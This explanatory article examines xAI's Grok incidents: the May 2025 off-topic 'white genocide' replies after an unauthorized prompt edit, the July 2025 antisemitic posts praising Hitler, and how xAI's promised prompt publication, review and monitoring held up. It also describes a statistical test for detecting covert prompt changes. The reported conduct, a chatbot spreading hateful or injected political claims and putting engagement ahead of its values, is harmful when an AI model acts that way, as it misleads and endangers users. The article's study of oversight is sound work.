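A mistake would explain why Grok's answers were off topic, but not why anyone wanted it to give a set answer about "white genocide". A mistake is therefore compatible with any theory about who was behind the change.

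### Comparisons and warnings

DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, compared the episode with one in February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers, Asian Nazi soldiers and a female pope, even for users who asked for white or male figures. Google had apparently been trying to avoid stereotyped results, such as all-male pictures of lawyers. Musk wrote at the time that the images had made Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all". DiResta argued that Grok was now doing what Musk had accused Google of, inserting a political stance between the question and the answer.

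Google paused the feature, explained what had happened and apologized, and according to Musk one of its senior executives spent an hour on the phone with him. xAI gave an explanation but did not apologize. The comparison is limited, however, because Gemini's images came from a design choice that went too far, while Grok's replies, if xAI's statement is accurate, came from an unauthorized change and did not reflect company policy.

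DiResta wanted companies to publish their prompts with a version history and to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news or an executive's decision. She thought xAI's promise to publish its prompts could be positive or could be "transparency theater". Nicolas Miailhe, the chief executive of the AI testing company PRISM Eval, told CNN that more transparency is generally better but that attackers can use a published prompt to work out how to subvert it.

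Several computer scientists were more worried that people could use chatbots to steer opinion deliberately. Golbeck said it was "awfully easy" for the people who control these systems to manipulate the version of the truth users get. Foulds and colleagues warned that a weaponized chatbot could shape what students learn or push vulnerable people toward violence. They noted that about 3% of employees click on phishing links, and argued that a similar share of a large platform's users would be enough to do enormous harm. The phishing comparison is an analogy, and nobody has measured whether Grok's replies persuaded anyone.

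The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, thought the episode might work against Musk. He argued that once people know an owner can control a chatbot, they should treat it with the same suspicion as a newspaper or cable channel. This depends on people noticing the interference, which was easy in this case because Grok's replies appeared under pictures of puppies. If the same paragraphs had gone only to people who asked about South Africa, few readers would have had reason to suspect a change. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler.

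### An employee acting alone, or an order from above

The most natural reading of xAI's statement is that an employee acted alone, and the company had blamed such a person in February. It is unclear why an employee would have taken this risk over a subject so closely associated with the company's owner. They may have wanted to please him, or to embarrass him, which the replies did. VentureBeat mentions both a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possibilities. If an employee did act alone, it is also unclear why xAI disclosed so little about the person. Ordinary caution about personnel matters would explain this, except that in February the company had revealed the employee's previous job.

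If Musk or a senior manager ordered the change, that would explain the choice of subject and xAI's silence about who was involved. It would not easily explain the word "unauthorized", unless xAI misled the public or meant only that the change had skipped review, no matter who requested it. People with that much authority also had little need to avoid review. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok had no inside knowledge, but the argument is reasonable. However, an owner who wanted an immediate change might not have waited for review, and the crude result looks hurried. xAI's promise to publish its prompts would be an odd choice for someone who wanted to control the bot in secret, though public embarrassment could have forced it.

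Gizmodo's alternative explanation, that someone tried to please Musk without being asked, requires the fewest extra assumptions. It would make "unauthorized" literally true and explain the choice of subject. It also resembles Babuschkin's description of the February employee, who thought the change would help. No direct evidence supports it over the other two explanations, and xAI holds the records that could settle the question, including the change log and any messages about the edit.

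## What became of the promised measures

xAI kept the first of its three promises within a day, when it began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub. The other two, tighter review of prompt changes and a monitoring team that would work around the clock, concern the inside of the company, where outsiders can see little. The best evidence about them comes from July 2025, when the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler.

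### The grok-prompts repository

GitHub keeps every earlier version of a file, so readers can see which lines xAI added to or deleted from its published prompts and on what date, though publishing a prompt does not stop anyone from changing it.

xAI's openness was unusual. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, from May 2025, named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies it had checked that made their prompts public. The early collection apparently covered the Grok 3 chat assistant, its DeepSearch research feature, a "Grok Explain" function on X and the @grok bot. Six months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that six of them, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published no prompts for their leading systems. By then xAI had added the prompts for Grok 4 and some text that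 it inserts when other companies use its models.

The institute wrote that xAI released its prompts "regularly", but the updates were already slowing. That November, xAI's GitHub page showed a last change on 2 September and 25 proposed changes from other people that xAI had neither accepted nor closed. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry from about the end of May 2026, puts the latest update six months earlier and rates the maintainers "Inactive". xAI must therefore have made at least one more change in late 2025, then none for about half a year.

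By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection of prompts extracted from chatbots, listed Grok 4.2 as xAI's latest model. The official repository probably did not include that model's prompts when SourcePulse checked it. It is unclear whether xAI resumed updating the repository in the second half of 2026.

While xAI was updating the repository, outsiders used it to track changes to Grok's prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of changes to the @grok bot's prompt. On 9 July 2025, the day after the Hitler posts, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a line allowing politically incorrect responses on the same condition. On 15 July it removed a passage that gave Grok a dry sense of humor and let it be vulgar. That day it also told Grok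 to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

xAI made the last change after users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI acknowledged this and pointed people to the new prompt, which allowed Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, to quote the exact wording of the fix in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. He also found a second edit, which told Grok not to trust search results about its own identity. When users asked for its surname, Grok had been searching the web and finding jokes about "MechaHitler", the name it had called itself on 8 July.

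### The missing lines

The repository was much less useful for explaining the Hitler posts. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI had published a new prompt that told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that these lines had caused the posts. Late on 11 July, xAI blamed different instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

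Grok followed these instructions for 16 hours, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that they did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts published on GitHub. The omission may be innocent, because xAI described the instructions as deprecated, and if it had retired them before the repository opened in May, it would never have posted them. Some of the wording was public anyway, since the instructions that TIME quotes in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) call Grok "extremely skeptical", as the May prompt did.

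Willison concluded that xAI's manual updates to the repository were "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted the repository to update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would prevent delays and selective publication, but they might not have included the July text. According to xAI, other code had added the old instructions unexpectedly, so an automatic copy of the main prompt file could have left them out. To include such text, the repository would have to record the full instructions the model received.

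Willison's post began with a different complaint, that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. Two updates he added later weakened this complaint. The refusal might have been a display fault, because the prompt contained formatting tags that the website failed to show. In a screenshot where Heavy seemed to print its prompt, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. Neither update affects his finding about the missing lines.

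The second update also shows why a published prompt is hard to verify. The file on GitHub is a copy, and it doesn't prove that the live system uses the same words. A user can ask the bot to recite its instructions and compare them with the file, but a bot that can search the web may recite the published copy. Even an accurate copy would leave out the Post Analysis and would not reveal any retraining of the model.

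### Detecting a change from the answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect a change without seeing the prompt. They borrowed a statistical test that other researchers had designed to detect copying of a company's secret prompt. An auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of open-ended questions on a sensitive topic, several times each, and later asks them all again. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the embeddings in each batch. The auditor measures how similar the two averages are.

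The auditor also needs to know how much difference chance alone would produce. For each question, the software pools the earlier and later answers, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups and measures the similarity again. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce groups as dissimilar as the real batches, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the interference by giving a model one prompt for the first batch and an altered prompt for the second. Some altered prompts gave the model a religious belief. Others gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this openly, and the questions were about politics in general, not the theory. The experiments used two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Across all experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 control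 comparisons, in which the prompt stayed the same.

For Grok 4, the researchers took the real prompt from xAI's repository and wrote one altered version with a conservative Christian slant. The test was right in all 50 comparisons, although a single altered prompt is little evidence of how it would handle others. They could not try the most relevant example, the unreleased prompt of 14 May.

The method is better at detecting that a model's answers have changed than at showing what caused the change. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typing error in a prompt can trigger an alarm, so an alarm does not show that anyone has slanted the answers. They did not test the method on changes made by fine-tuning. An auditor who ran it daily on one topic at the 5% threshold should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. The @grok bot would be harder to audit than the models in the experiments because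 it draws on live posts and search results, so its answers would shift with the news even if nobody had changed the prompt.

The test would be most useful for detecting changes less obvious than the one in May 2025, and it would work best alongside an up-to-date repository. If the test raised an alarm on a day when xAI had published no change, outsiders would have a specific question to put to the company.

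### Review of changes and the July failure

xAI's second promise was to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Such a rule can stop one person from acting alone. It cannot help if the reviewers approve a bad change, if the person who wants the change can overrule them, or if the change happens in a part of the system that the rule does not cover.

Grok's posts of 8 July came less than eight weeks later. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp as "future fascists". Grok commented on the Jewish surname, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it chose Hitler. Czopek quotes another reply in which Grok recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps.

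xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was far more detailed than the one it had given in May. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path" went live. Upstream code does its work before the model writes a reply. The update brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in effect for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part contributes. It singled out the line about offending people, another telling Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, and a third telling it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. This time xAI also apologized.

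xAI did not call this update unauthorized or say that anyone had evaded review. Neumann and colleagues do attach the phrase "unauthorized changes" to the July posts, but it comes from xAI's account of May. Either reviewers approved the July update without noticing what it would do, or the new checks applied to the prompt and not to the code that added text to it. In both cases xAI could have kept its promise to the letter and still had the July failure.

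The clearest failure was in testing. If the old instructions returned unexpectedly, as xAI said, then nobody had checked the complete text the model would receive closely enough, or tried it on enough hostile threads. xAI experimented with the wording after the damage was done. Its list of remedies, reproduced on a web page called *groks instructies*, includes additional end-to-end testing, or testing the whole system together.

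Intent is harder to rule out entirely. Nothing suggests that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, but the company did want it to be less politically correct. It stated this in the prompt it published that weekend and restored a similar line on 12 July. On the same day Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and "mechahitler". In the post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in through the underlying model. He may have been working on a test version, but the post shows that the company's owner was directly involved in the wording that xAI had promised to put under review.

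Musk's post is also hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, since a small change of wording could not push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison added that even if the prompt was the trigger, a few sentences could have had that effect only if xAI had a looser approach to safety than its competitors.

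### The monitoring team

A monitoring team can shorten the time a bad change stays live, though it cannot prevent the change. xAI has published nothing to show whether it set up the 24-hour team it promised, how many people work on it or how quickly they respond. The July timetable is the closest available measure of xAI's response time.

The update went live at about 11 PM, and xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM the next day. xAI said it noticed the undesired responses "on the morning of July 8" and immediately began investigating. If that means before noon in California, at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown. The rest of the delay came before xAI noticed the problem, and much of it was overnight, when a team on duty around the clock should make the most difference.

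xAI was apparently no faster than it had been before the promise. In May, about twelve and a half hours after the change, many of the off-topic replies had already disappeared. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside xAI knows when it restored the May prompt, and the July update began at night, when fewer Americans were using the bot. The team may not have been ready in July, or it may have existed and missed the problem. Without any record of its work, these possibilities look the same from outside.

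### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024 and lost his job on 15 September 2025, has since given an inside account of the company's attitude to safety. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his allegations in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). No court has ruled on them.

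Kim says that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and resisted guardrails before the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. He rejects the explanation that bad code caused the Hitler posts and blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a perceived bias in the model. xAI also blamed instructions, but it described an accident, while Kim describes a deliberate attempt to change Grok's politics. He does not blame Musk for the lack of safeguards. According to the complaint, Musk expected proper safety testing and told Kim in September that Ba could not name any rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models.

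If this is true, it supports the view that testing was weak, but it is less useful for judging whether xAI kept its May promises. The complaint does not mention the "white genocide" replies, the review of prompt changes or the monitoring team, although Kim worked at xAI throughout that period and began a study of Grok's political bias in June 2025. He also alleges that most of the safety team left after he did, but the promised monitoring team may have been a separate group.

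Kim has an interest in the outcome because he is seeking damages and says xAI fired him partly to avoid giving him company shares. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and neither appears to have answered the allegations publicly since.

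### Outside auditors

SpaceX has now made a commitment that could let an outsider examine some of this. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to set up an in-house safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

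An auditor with access to xAI's change logs could check who approved a prompt, whether the published copy matched the live one and how long the company took to respond to a failure. The announcement requires none of these checks. The controls it describes are meant to keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a different danger from an employee rewriting a chatbot's instructions. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.
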